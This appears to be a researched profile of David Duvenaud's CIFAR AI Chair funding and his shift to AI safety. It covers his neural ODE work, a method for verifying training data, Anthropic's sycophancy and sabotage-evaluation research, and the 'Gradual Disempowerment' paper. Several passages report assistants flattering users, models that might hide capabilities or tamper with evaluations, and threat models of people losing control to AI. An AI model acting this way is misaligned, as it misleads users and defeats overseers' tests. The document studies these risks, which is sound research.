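# David Duvenaud's Canada CIFAR AI Chair and his move into AI safety

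## What is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and what has it paid for?

David Duvenaud, an associate professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto, has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since January 2021. The chair is a five-year research award that the federal government pays for, and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, renewed his in May 2026. Duvenaud took his doctorate at Cambridge, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard and came to Toronto in July 2016, according to the curriculum vitae on his university page. He also co-founded the Vector Institute, the national AI institute in Toronto. He first became known for neural ordinary differential equations, a way of building neural networks using calculus. He has since turned to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He led a team at the AI company Anthropic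 from June 2023 to October 2024, and in January 2025 he and five colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper on how people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them.

Two terms come up throughout his later work. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system such as a state or a market, does what people want. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

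### How the chair works

CIFAR is a non-profit organisation, founded in 1982, that brings researchers together across disciplines and countries. In 2017 the federal government chose it to lead the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a programme to keep AI researchers in Canada and attract others. The government put $125 million into the first phase, including $86.5 million for the chairs, according to an evaluation by the department responsible for the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2022). (All sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs in 2018.

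One of three national institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector in Toronto) must nominate a researcher for a chair, and CIFAR then approves the nomination for a five-year term. The chairholder joins the institute while remaining a university professor. Duvenaud holds his chair through Vector.

CIFAR's funding agreements with the institutes allow four kinds of spending: graduate students, a salary supplement for the chairholder, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED examined one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to graduate students' pay and training and 40% to salary supplements. If Duvenaud's chair followed the same pattern, its $150,000 a year would include about $63,000 for students and $60,000 on top of his salary, but his own split could be quite different because the figures cover a whole institute. The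 programme also supports postdoctoral researchers. Chairs mainly pay for people, while the federal strategy funds large-scale computing separately, with $40 million in the 2021 budget.

The evaluation shows what CIFAR counts. Between 2017–18 and 2020–21, the chairs reported 2,397 peer-reviewed publications, 465 media interviews and 118 international policy consultations. A professor who changes subject halfway through a term still adds to all of these totals.

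Neither CIFAR's 2018 description of the chairs nor its current programme page gives terms for chairholders who take leave from their university. People ISED interviewed named the chance to hold joint positions with industry as one of the programme's attractions, so a company job is evidently compatible with a chair. Duvenaud spent about sixteen months of his first term at Anthropic. It is unclear from the general rules whether his chair money continued in full or paused during that time.

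### The sums

Duvenaud lists his grants and awards with their values. These are the ones worth $100,000 or more:

| Year | Award | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Canada Research Chair, Tier II | $500,000 |
| 2017 | NVIDIA research grant | $250,000 |
| 2017 | NSERC Discovery Grant | $140,000 |
| 2021 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | $750,000 |
| 2021 | Ontario Early Researcher Award | $140,000 |
| 2022 | Sloan Research Fellowship | $150,000 |
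| 2024 | Schwartz Reisman Chair | $500,000 |
| 2026 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, renewal | $750,000 |

The CIFAR chair was the largest single award on the list both times Duvenaud received it, and it averages $150,000 a year over five years. His Canada Research Chair, a separate federal award open to fields outside AI, was worth less. Canada Research Chairs' *Nominate a Chair* lists a Tier 2 chair at $100,000 a year for five years, paid to the university, which is consistent with his $500,000 total. On those terms it would have ended around 2022, early in his first CIFAR term. In 2024, Duvenaud became the first holder of the Schwartz Reisman Chair, awarded by the University of Toronto's institute for technology and society.

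The funding Duvenaud lists from 2021 to 2025, including small prizes, totals about $1.55 million. The CIFAR chair accounts for just under half. It was his main research award while his research subject was changing, but he also had other funding, including a second chair of comparable size by 2024.

### A renewal in the last round

The programme nearly ran out of money before Duvenaud's renewal. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the government that they would be unable to recruit researchers after 31 March 2026, according to paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026), a Canadian Press story. They asked for another $186 million and pointed out that earlier chairholders had already left for Elon Musk's xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The federal budget that autumn did not include the money. Duvenaud's first five years, counted from the announcement in January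 2021, ended in January 2026, while the funding was still undecided.

CIFAR announced the next round on 21 May 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, listed 42 chairs, 22 new and 20 renewed, which brought the total to 143. Duvenaud was one of three renewals at Vector. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, reported that the $24 million was the last of the $162.2 million CIFAR had available. The new terms run to the end of the funding cycle in 2031. Split evenly, the $24 million comes to about $571,000 a chair. Duvenaud's award is $750,000, so either the awards differ in size or part of his money comes from outside the $24 million.

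Two weeks later the government published a new national strategy, *AI for All*. It will raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. CIFAR welcomed the plan the same day in its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). The programme is therefore less likely to lapse, for now.

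### The research he was known for

When Duvenaud received the chair, his department described his work as "constructing deep probabilistic models to help predict, explain and design things" (University of Toronto, *David Duvenaud named CIFAR AI Chair for research benefiting society*, 2021). A deep probabilistic model is a neural network that produces a range of possible answers, each with a probability, where an ordinary network might produce only one. A doctor using such a model to predict a patient's blood pressure over time would get a range of values, which would be wider where there was less data.

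His best-known paper, "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations", won a best paper award in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He wrote it with Ricky Chen, Yulia Rubanova and Jesse Bettencourt. The idea starts from an ordinary network, which passes data through a stack of layers. Write h for the list of numbers that the network holds at a given layer. In one common design, the residual network, each layer works out a correction and adds it to what came in:

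h(next layer) = h(this layer) + f(h, t)

Here t is the number of the layer and f is the correction, which the network learns from data. Now suppose that each layer covers only a small step of size Δ and makes a correspondingly small correction:

h(t + Δ) = h(t) + Δ · f(h, t)

Subtract h(t) from both sides, divide by Δ, and let Δ shrink towards zero. The left side becomes the rate at which h changes, and what remains is an ordinary differential equation:

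dh/dt = f(h, t)

One learned function replaces the stack of layers. At every point, it gives the direction and speed at which the numbers should move. The network's input is the starting value h(0), and its output is the value of h at a later time, such as h(1). The computer calculates the output with a differential equation solver, the same kind of software that engineers use to predict a satellite's path.

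A simple example shows how a residual network relates to a differential equation. Let f(h, t) = −h, so that h shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, and start from h = 1. A single layer covering the whole interval from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Two layers, each covering half the interval, give 0.5 and then 0.25. Four layers give about 0.32. As the number of layers grows, the result approaches the equation's exact solution, about 0.37. A residual network is in this sense a rough solver with a fixed number of steps, and the 2018 paper replaces it with a more accurate solver that adjusts its step size.

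One practical gain is lower memory use. Training a network requires computing how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error, which is normally done by storing the values at every layer and working backwards through them. Chen and his co-authors instead solved a second differential equation backwards in time, which yields the same information without the stored values, so memory use stays the same however many steps the solver takes. Another gain is that t can stand for real time. Hospital records have measurements at irregular intervals, which layered models handle poorly, while a differential equation has a value at any moment. The models can be slow, however, because training can produce an f so complicated that the solver needs many steps. Duvenaud and his students worked on that problem in a 2020 paper on learning equations that are easy to solve.

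The papers from the first two years of the chair continue this line of work. "Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations" (2022) lets the network's parameters drift randomly with depth, so that the model represents a family of networks and can quantify its uncertainty. "Oops I Took a Gradient" (2021), which earned an honourable mention at ICML, another of the field's main conferences, presents a method for sampling from complicated distributions over discrete objects, such as strings of zeros and ones. A standard sampler proposes changes more or less at random, whereas this method uses the slope of the probability function to estimate which change is worth trying. "Complex Momentum for Learning in Games" (2022) is about training systems in which several networks compete. All of this work aims to make models more capable or better calibrated, and none of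 it concerns catastrophic risk.

### An award to a person

In its current biography, *David Duvenaud*, CIFAR writes that his research "focuses on AGI governance, evaluation, and mitigating catastrophic risks from future systems" and no longer mentions deep probabilistic models. Those models still appear in the list of publications below, where all five papers date from 2019 to 2022 and none is about safety. Someone evidently updated the description but not the rest of the page, which still calls him an assistant professor, a title that no longer matches his curriculum vitae.

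A conventional project grant would have made such a change awkward, because it pays for the particular research the applicant promised. The chair funds a person, who largely chooses the topic. In its 2018 description of the programme, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, CIFAR wrote that the chairs would give top researchers "the freedom to carry out research, train students, and interact with industry". Nominees had to be leaders in their field of AI, or early-career researchers who showed signs of becoming leaders. The only condition on subject matter was that a chairholder's expertise had to fit the research priorities of the nominating institute. That condition is loose, because it applies to the choice of person and an AI institute's priorities can be broad. On its current programme page, CIFAR gives drug discovery, autonomous vehicles and natural language processing among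 its examples of what chairs work on.

Interviewees for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) saw this latitude as a strength, praising five years of stable, flexible money because it allows "quick pivots (e.g., AI safety)". Many interviewees in such evaluations benefit from the programme, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality, but it is more useful as a description of what the rules permit. Duvenaud's case closely fits that description. CIFAR also renewed his chair years after he had changed subject, which suggests that neither it nor Vector held the change against him.

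Other chair holders have the same freedom to pursue different aims. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, had his Vector chair renewed in the same round. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build AI that improves itself, which investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round, as Hemmadi reported. Duvenaud's chair therefore does not mean that Canada decided to fund AI safety, since the same federal programme supports both his research on how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong and a researcher whose company is trying to speed its arrival.

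Canada funds AI safety research separately from the chairs. In November 2024 the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with $50 million over five years. Part of the institute's work goes through a CIFAR research programme that pays Canadian and foreign experts to study AI safety, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a ministerial briefing. That programme starts from the topic, so it would not fund a researcher to work on faster samplers. It is easy to confuse with the chairs because CIFAR administers both.

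There is almost no public information about which of Duvenaud's papers the chair paid for. Duvenaud lists his grants and publications separately, without saying which grants funded which publications. CIFAR lists five "relevant publications" in his biography but does not attribute any of them to chair money, and two of the five, from 2019 and 2020, came out before he had the chair.

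## How did he come to AI safety, and what did he do at Anthropic?

Duvenaud's publications shifted abruptly to AI safety in 2023, but by then he had been interested in the subject for about ten years. He spoke at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on threats to human survival, in January 2014 and July 2015. He helped organise NeurIPS workshops on reliable machine learning in 2016 and aligned AI in 2017. In June 2018 he spoke at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

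The workshops are better evidence of an interest in alignment than the talks. Duvenaud's curriculum vitae lists the talks without titles, and in July 2015 he also spoke at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and two university groups, so he may just have been presenting his ordinary research at the Oxford institute too. Organising a workshop on alignment takes some interest in the subject, but his publication list up to 2022 contains no paper on alignment or catastrophic risk.

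In February 2022, a year into the chair, Duvenaud gave an interview to Vael Gates, who was asking AI researchers what they thought about the risks of AI. In the transcript, *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he calls himself a "hanger-on to the AI safety world". He guessed that he had spent 400 or 500 hours trying to do safety research, but he had dropped his projects halfway, which he was a little ashamed of, and could not name any concrete contribution. One idea concerned AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. If a distracted driver crashes, a naive system might conclude that the driver wanted to crash. Duvenaud and his collaborators found such points too obvious to write up, but other people then published them, and the papers turned out to be useful.

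Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a profile of Geoffrey Hinton, gives an earlier date for when Duvenaud started to specialise in safety: "two years ago", which would be about 2021. The two accounts are compatible if he decided to change direction around then but had few results until 2023. The interview with Gates is probably more reliable about what he was doing, because he gave it at the time and had no later career to explain.

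His reasons were partly personal. He told Gates that he admired people in AI safety for being honest with themselves about what they were doing with their lives. He was less impressed by his own reasons for staying in his field, which he called a "really fun niche" that suited someone who liked working out ideas in a small group. By then, he also expected automation to push most people to the margins of the economy.

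Duvenaud held back from moving into safety because, as he told Toronto Life, he feared that it would hurt his students' chances of being hired, and that he would lose opportunities himself if he seemed like "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". The mood changed in early 2023, when thousands of researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI. The best known, from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Duvenaud discussed it on CBC Radio on 31 March and on the BBC's Newsnight on 3 April. In June he joined Anthropic, and his advisory roles at the AI company Cohere and the investment firm Radical Ventures ended the same month.

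In January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked Duvenaud how his colleagues had received his newer work. He credited tenure, which he said exists so that someone like him can "work on some crazy direction that most people disagree with". He did not mention the CIFAR chair in that answer.

### Checking a developer's training data

His first safety paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, came out in July 2023, a month after he started at Anthropic. It lists only his Toronto and Vector affiliations, and he must have done most of the work before he left. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how an AI developer could prove to an outsider which data it had used to train a model. The outsider, whom they call the verifier, could be a regulator, a customer or another country that has agreed to limits on military AI. An auditor can use the training data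 to decide what to test. If a model has learned from texts on breaking into computers, for example, the auditor should test its hacking skills. A developer that has broken the rules therefore has a reason to lie about the data.

The verifier could simply repeat the training and see whether the same model comes out. But a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. Choi and colleagues proposed a cheaper procedure:

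1. Before training, the developer puts the dataset through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint sets the model's random starting point and the order in which it will see the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
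4. The verifier runs quick tests on every checkpoint, then retrains a few short stretches that look suspicious and compares the results.

The first step stops a developer who trained on forbidden data from later constructing an innocent dataset that would have produced the same model. Changing a single character of the data would change the fingerprint, and therefore the whole order of training.

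The quick tests rely on a pattern that the three researchers found in language models: a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on held-out text stays at 3.0. Before the model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage is also about 3.0, so M is zero. Just after training on it, the loss might be 2.8, which raises M to 0.2. If the developer claims to have used the passage between two checkpoints but M does not jump there, the checkpoint may be a fake. The verifier averages over many passages because a single passage is weak evidence.

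Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on the Pythia models, whose developers publish the order of their training data. The new tests sampled 1% of the data and used 1.3% of the computing power of the original training. They detected one false history made by joining two training runs and another whose fake checkpoints were averages of real ones. They could also detect when the developer had skipped part of the data it claimed to have used.

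Secretly added data were harder to catch. The verifier cannot test for a passage it doesn't know about, so it can find the addition only by choosing the right stretch of training and rerunning it. A modest addition to a few stretches, such as a handful of copyrighted books or the data for a small backdoor, would escape detection. The method also requires the developer to trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues present it as a first proposal and do not prove that it is secure.

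The procedure does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, because nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn a language model into an assistant. A regulator could use the procedure to check only the earlier stage of training.

The acknowledgements list a federal doctoral scholarship for Choi and fellowships from the American funder Open Philanthropy for Choi and Shavit, but do not mention CIFAR.

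### Assistants that agree too readily

Training on human ratings can also make an assistant less honest. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Duvenaud is fourth of the 19 authors on this Anthropic paper, but its contributions note credits him only with commenting on the draft.

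The team tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, the assistants gave more positive feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least. When users credited famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

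To find out why, Sharma and colleagues looked at 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

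Developers use such comparisons to train a preference model, which scores an assistant's responses as a human rater would. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model preferred a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

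Human ratings only partly explain the sycophancy. Some of it was present before reinforcement learning began, and choosing responses with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two of the three kinds the team measured.

All five assistants are now obsolete, but the problem has persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

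### The job and the policy behind it

Duvenaud led Anthropic's five-person Alignment Evaluations team while on sabbatical from the University of Toronto, and stayed at the company until October 2024. He also led research projects on jailbreaks and sabotage, according to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The university's notice for an October 2025 lecture, *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals*, describes the sabbatical as complete, though some biographies from that year still place him at Anthropic.

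The team existed because of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy commits the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. In the original version, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. These commitments depend on sound tests. If a model could hide its abilities or interfere with a test, the company might believe the model was below a threshold it had already crossed.

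The team therefore had to provide evidence that the models "couldn't have" disrupted the evaluations, Duvenaud said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future*. He added that most people were fairly sure the models of the time posed no such danger, but that it is hard to prove something is impossible. The team's main paper, "Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models" (October 2024), tested whether models could undermine human oversight and decisions. It concluded that simple safeguards were enough for the models of the day but probably not for much more capable ones.

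Anthropic has revised the policy several times since he left. The third version, from February 2026, no longer contains the unconditional promise to pause, and it adds regular public reports on risk. The policy now leaves the company more discretion than it did when Duvenaud's team was building tests for it.

### From a test score to a threshold

A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm. In a short talk in October 2024, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud explained why the results are hard to use. One of his examples was a Google DeepMind test in which a model tries to persuade a person to give $20 to charity. The test measures how often the model succeeds, but nobody knows what success rate would mean the model is dangerous.

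A model's failure on a test is not very reassuring either. Duvenaud said that a model that could guess your password by looking at you would be frightening, but plenty of dangerous people cannot do that. The difficulty of a test can also depend almost entirely on how the testers set it up. It may be trivial for a model to mislead a novice who trusts it and nearly impossible to mislead an expert, and it is unclear which one the target of a real attack would resemble. His team tried setting thresholds for combinations of skills, such as hacking and planning, but could not defend its choices.

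His alternative was to start from the harm and work backwards. Suppose a developer worries that its assistant could talk users into sending away money they cannot afford. The developer expects 200,000 conversations a year and decides that it could accept at most ten such cases (the numbers are invented). The highest acceptable rate is then

10 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 20,000

Suppose testers hold 100 trial conversations and the assistant never does it. At the usual 95% confidence level, that only rules out rates above about 3%, and a rate of 3% would mean 6,000 cases a year. The testers would need about 60,000 clean trials to rule out rates above 1 in 20,000. If human reviewers could stop nine out of ten cases before any money moved, the acceptable rate would rise to 1 in 2,000, and about 6,000 clean trials would be enough.

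The calculation turns a vague question about danger into one that testers can answer, but somebody still has to choose the number ten, and no test can do that. The trials also have to resemble real use, including whatever makes a real attack hard. Duvenaud cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks the hard part of a large attack is not striking too early. A short test would miss that difficulty. Duvenaud called his team's tests a step in the right direction but said they still did not show exactly where to set the thresholds.

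He came to see a larger gap in what such policies cover. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that advanced AI could lead to job losses, greater surveillance and changes in how people treat one another, and that most companies' policies do not commit them to preventing any of this as long as it happens gradually and legally. He did not attribute the gap to negligence, since it is unclear what a single company could do about such changes. But he thought few people appreciated "how narrow the formal safety efforts of these companies are" compared with the changes the companies themselves expect.

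He repeated the criticism to 80,000 Hours in 2026 and traced his later work to a question he used to ask people at the AI labs. If they succeeded in building an AGI that did what it was told, how would it end up running a country, and wouldn't the government demand a version that never refused an order?

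## What does "Gradual Disempowerment" argue, and does the argument hold?

Duvenaud had asked the AI labs how an obedient AGI would end up running a country, and that question became the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Most earlier warnings involve a sudden takeover, in which an AI system hides its aims until it is strong enough to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that requires no plotting, in which companies, governments and individuals each replace people with AI because it works better, and people's losses of control add up.

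"Gradual Disempowerment" has two equal first authors, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and Raymond Douglas of Telic Research, and four other authors, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and Duvenaud. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud credited Kulveit with the part about culture. A version appeared at ICML in 2025 as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. It contains no experiments, so its case rests on reasoning and historical comparisons.

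### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in this order:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
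4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift at once, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

Deliberate acts such as voting produce what the paper calls explicit alignment. Implicit alignment arises because institutions depend on people. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money to buy it, which most of them earn by working, and no vote is needed. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

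The paper also distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live as well as they do now, or better, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. (The two figures overlap because the first is a share of spending and the second a share of income.) Most people earn by working and spend what they earn, so companies do well by making what people want. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages. Unless money reaches them some other way, they also lose their say over what the economy produces.

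Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so they did not break this loop. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate, and AI could eventually do both. A company that waits for human approval may then lose business to one that lets AI decide at once. Companies can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person needs years of training, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and following employment laws. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

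In one of the paper's scenarios, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

Under relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while a growing share of the economy served AI operations. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become unaffordable, even if entertainment were almost free.

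### Culture

Kulveit and his co-authors treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, these have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's extreme example, in the 80,000 Hours interview, was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as rejecting violence and sex. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, an idea can survive even if it ruins the people who believe it.

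The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small.

Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the more recent example of OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o in August 2025. So many users were attached to the model that the company gave in to the outcry. He agreed that this was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but it made him expect that many people will campaign for AI systems to have resources and rights.

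The interviewer raised an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher who had written a response to the paper. Davidson argued that AI will make the books and films people want as long as people do most of the spending. Duvenaud accepted that a market for human culture could last, but he thought it would become a small niche beside the culture that machines make for one another. The cultural argument is therefore hard to separate from the economic one, because if people keep their money, they also keep much of their influence over culture.

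### The state

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. That need gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that reason.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from wages, through income tax and taxes on what workers buy. Some decades later, AI does most of the work. The government still collects $100 billion, but only $5 billion comes from wages, and most of the rest comes from the profits of AI companies.

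| Event | Change in revenue when wages bring in $80 billion | Change in revenue when wages bring in $5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better schools raise wages by 2% | +$1.6 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| A general strike stops all human work for a month | −$6.7 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| An epidemic keeps 5% of workers at home for a year | −$4 billion | −$0.25 billion |

If the better schools cost $1 billion a year, they pay for themselves while the state mainly taxes wages, but lose $900 million a year once it mainly taxes AI profits. The government then also has less reason to protect workers from disease, and less reason to consult them before it changes a law, because it can wait out a strike. It may try much harder to consult the few companies that now pay most of the taxes.

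Besides money, governments have elections as a reason to treat people well. Citizens can vote out a government that closes schools, so the argument also depends on elections ceasing to protect them. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest several ways this could happen. Politicians may come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that citizens cannot follow. Surveillance could let the authorities stop protests before they grow. A government could also replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines built to obey.

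The main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Duvenaud compared Saudi Arabia, where many members of a privileged class have comfortable posts but little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democratic government shared out the oil wealth. The contrast supports the idea that a government that does not need its people can ignore them, but it also suggests that good institutions can prevent this if they are in place before the oil money arrives. Neither country fully tests the argument, because both still need people to run the state and much of the economy.

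Duvenaud also drew on the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s. Large armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, so rulers needed educated recruits, and reluctant elites gave way. Duvenaud reasoned that if competition once forced rulers to give ordinary people more power, it could later force them to take it back. But many democracies have since ended conscription without taking away the vote. This is only mildly reassuring, because they still needed their citizens as workers.

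### How one failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one social system's influence on another can do damage as easily as it can correct problems. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry with a much larger share of the economy would have more money to spend on such influence and more to gain from it.

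A policy that solves an economic problem can create a political one. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income, it would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work. Duvenaud also expects politics to become harsher, because people who live on a shared fund can gain at one another's expense, whereas a worker who earns more today usually takes nothing from the neighbours. He told 80,000 Hours that many people would become full-time activists and that governments might restrict protest to stay in control.

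### The proposed remedies

The paper groups its proposals under four aims:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track AI's share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes, how much popular content comes from AI, and how complex laws have become.
- **Limits on AI.** Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people.
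- **Stronger human influence.** This includes faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- **Alignment of whole systems.** Researchers would study how to keep a society of people and AI systems serving human values, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment".

The limits are mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. They would need international agreement, and the more wealth they cost, the stronger the temptation to evade them. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The fourth aim is a research programme, and the other three ultimately depend on it.

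### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard answer to fears of mass unemployment is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it cannot do everything at once, so it still makes sense to leave some work to people. Duvenaud accepted the principle in his 80,000 Hours interview but pointed out that it guarantees only some wage, which may be too low to make hiring worth the trouble.

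If AI can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, including what the same computing power could have earned elsewhere, no employer will pay a person more than $5 for the same work. If checking the person's work costs $6, the AI would be cheaper even if the person worked for free. Duvenaud compared human workers to 12-year-olds, whom few employers would want even at a dollar an hour.

Comparative advantage could still delay the problem for a long time, especially while computing power is scarce. But the argument does not require everyone to be unemployed, because a large fall in labour's share of income would by itself weaken workers' bargaining power and the state's reliance on them.

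### Ownership of the machines

People who lose their wages could still live well if they own the AI and receive its profits. Duvenaud called this kind of protection a great idea but doubted that it would last. He compared these owners to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections. Entrepreneurs still captured most of the new wealth, and as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer even as the country grew much richer. English kings likewise went from absolute rulers to figureheads.

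These comparisons are mainly evidence of relative disempowerment. The aristocrats lost influence but did not starve, and their influence went to other people. The kings are a poor example of gradual change because they gave up much of their power after a civil war and a revolution.

Duvenaud also observed that Anthropic and xAI were still privately held when he gave the interview. Ordinary people could not invest in them directly and so were missing one of the largest creations of wealth in history.

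Duvenaud thinks the greater danger comes later, when the economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he imagined monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, and some even own index funds. But the city keeps bidding for the land and taxing it, until the monkeys have to sell and then run out of money for rent. People with a fixed income could be priced out in the same way if land prices rose faster than their dividends.

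The argument depends on property owners' income falling behind, and Duvenaud could not show that it would. He told 80,000 Hours, "I don't have a slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small income from property forever. He said they might plausibly keep one, but would be in a very vulnerable position. This is the weakest part of the case for absolute disempowerment. If the law continues to protect property, a tiny share of a vastly larger economy could keep everyone comfortable.

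### Advice from aligned AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection on LessWrong. If AI systems truly serve the people who own them, those people can ask what will happen to their power and change course if they are going to lose it. Greenblatt expected that at least some people would keep control for purely selfish reasons, without any grand agreement, since shareholders and politicians don't want to lose their companies and offices. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else.

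Duvenaud replied that this was an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and that Greenblatt might be right. He was unsure about cooperation, since countries in an arms race can all see the danger and still fail to stop. AI diplomats might make bargaining easier or just invent cleverer threats. He said the main question was how hard it is to coordinate.

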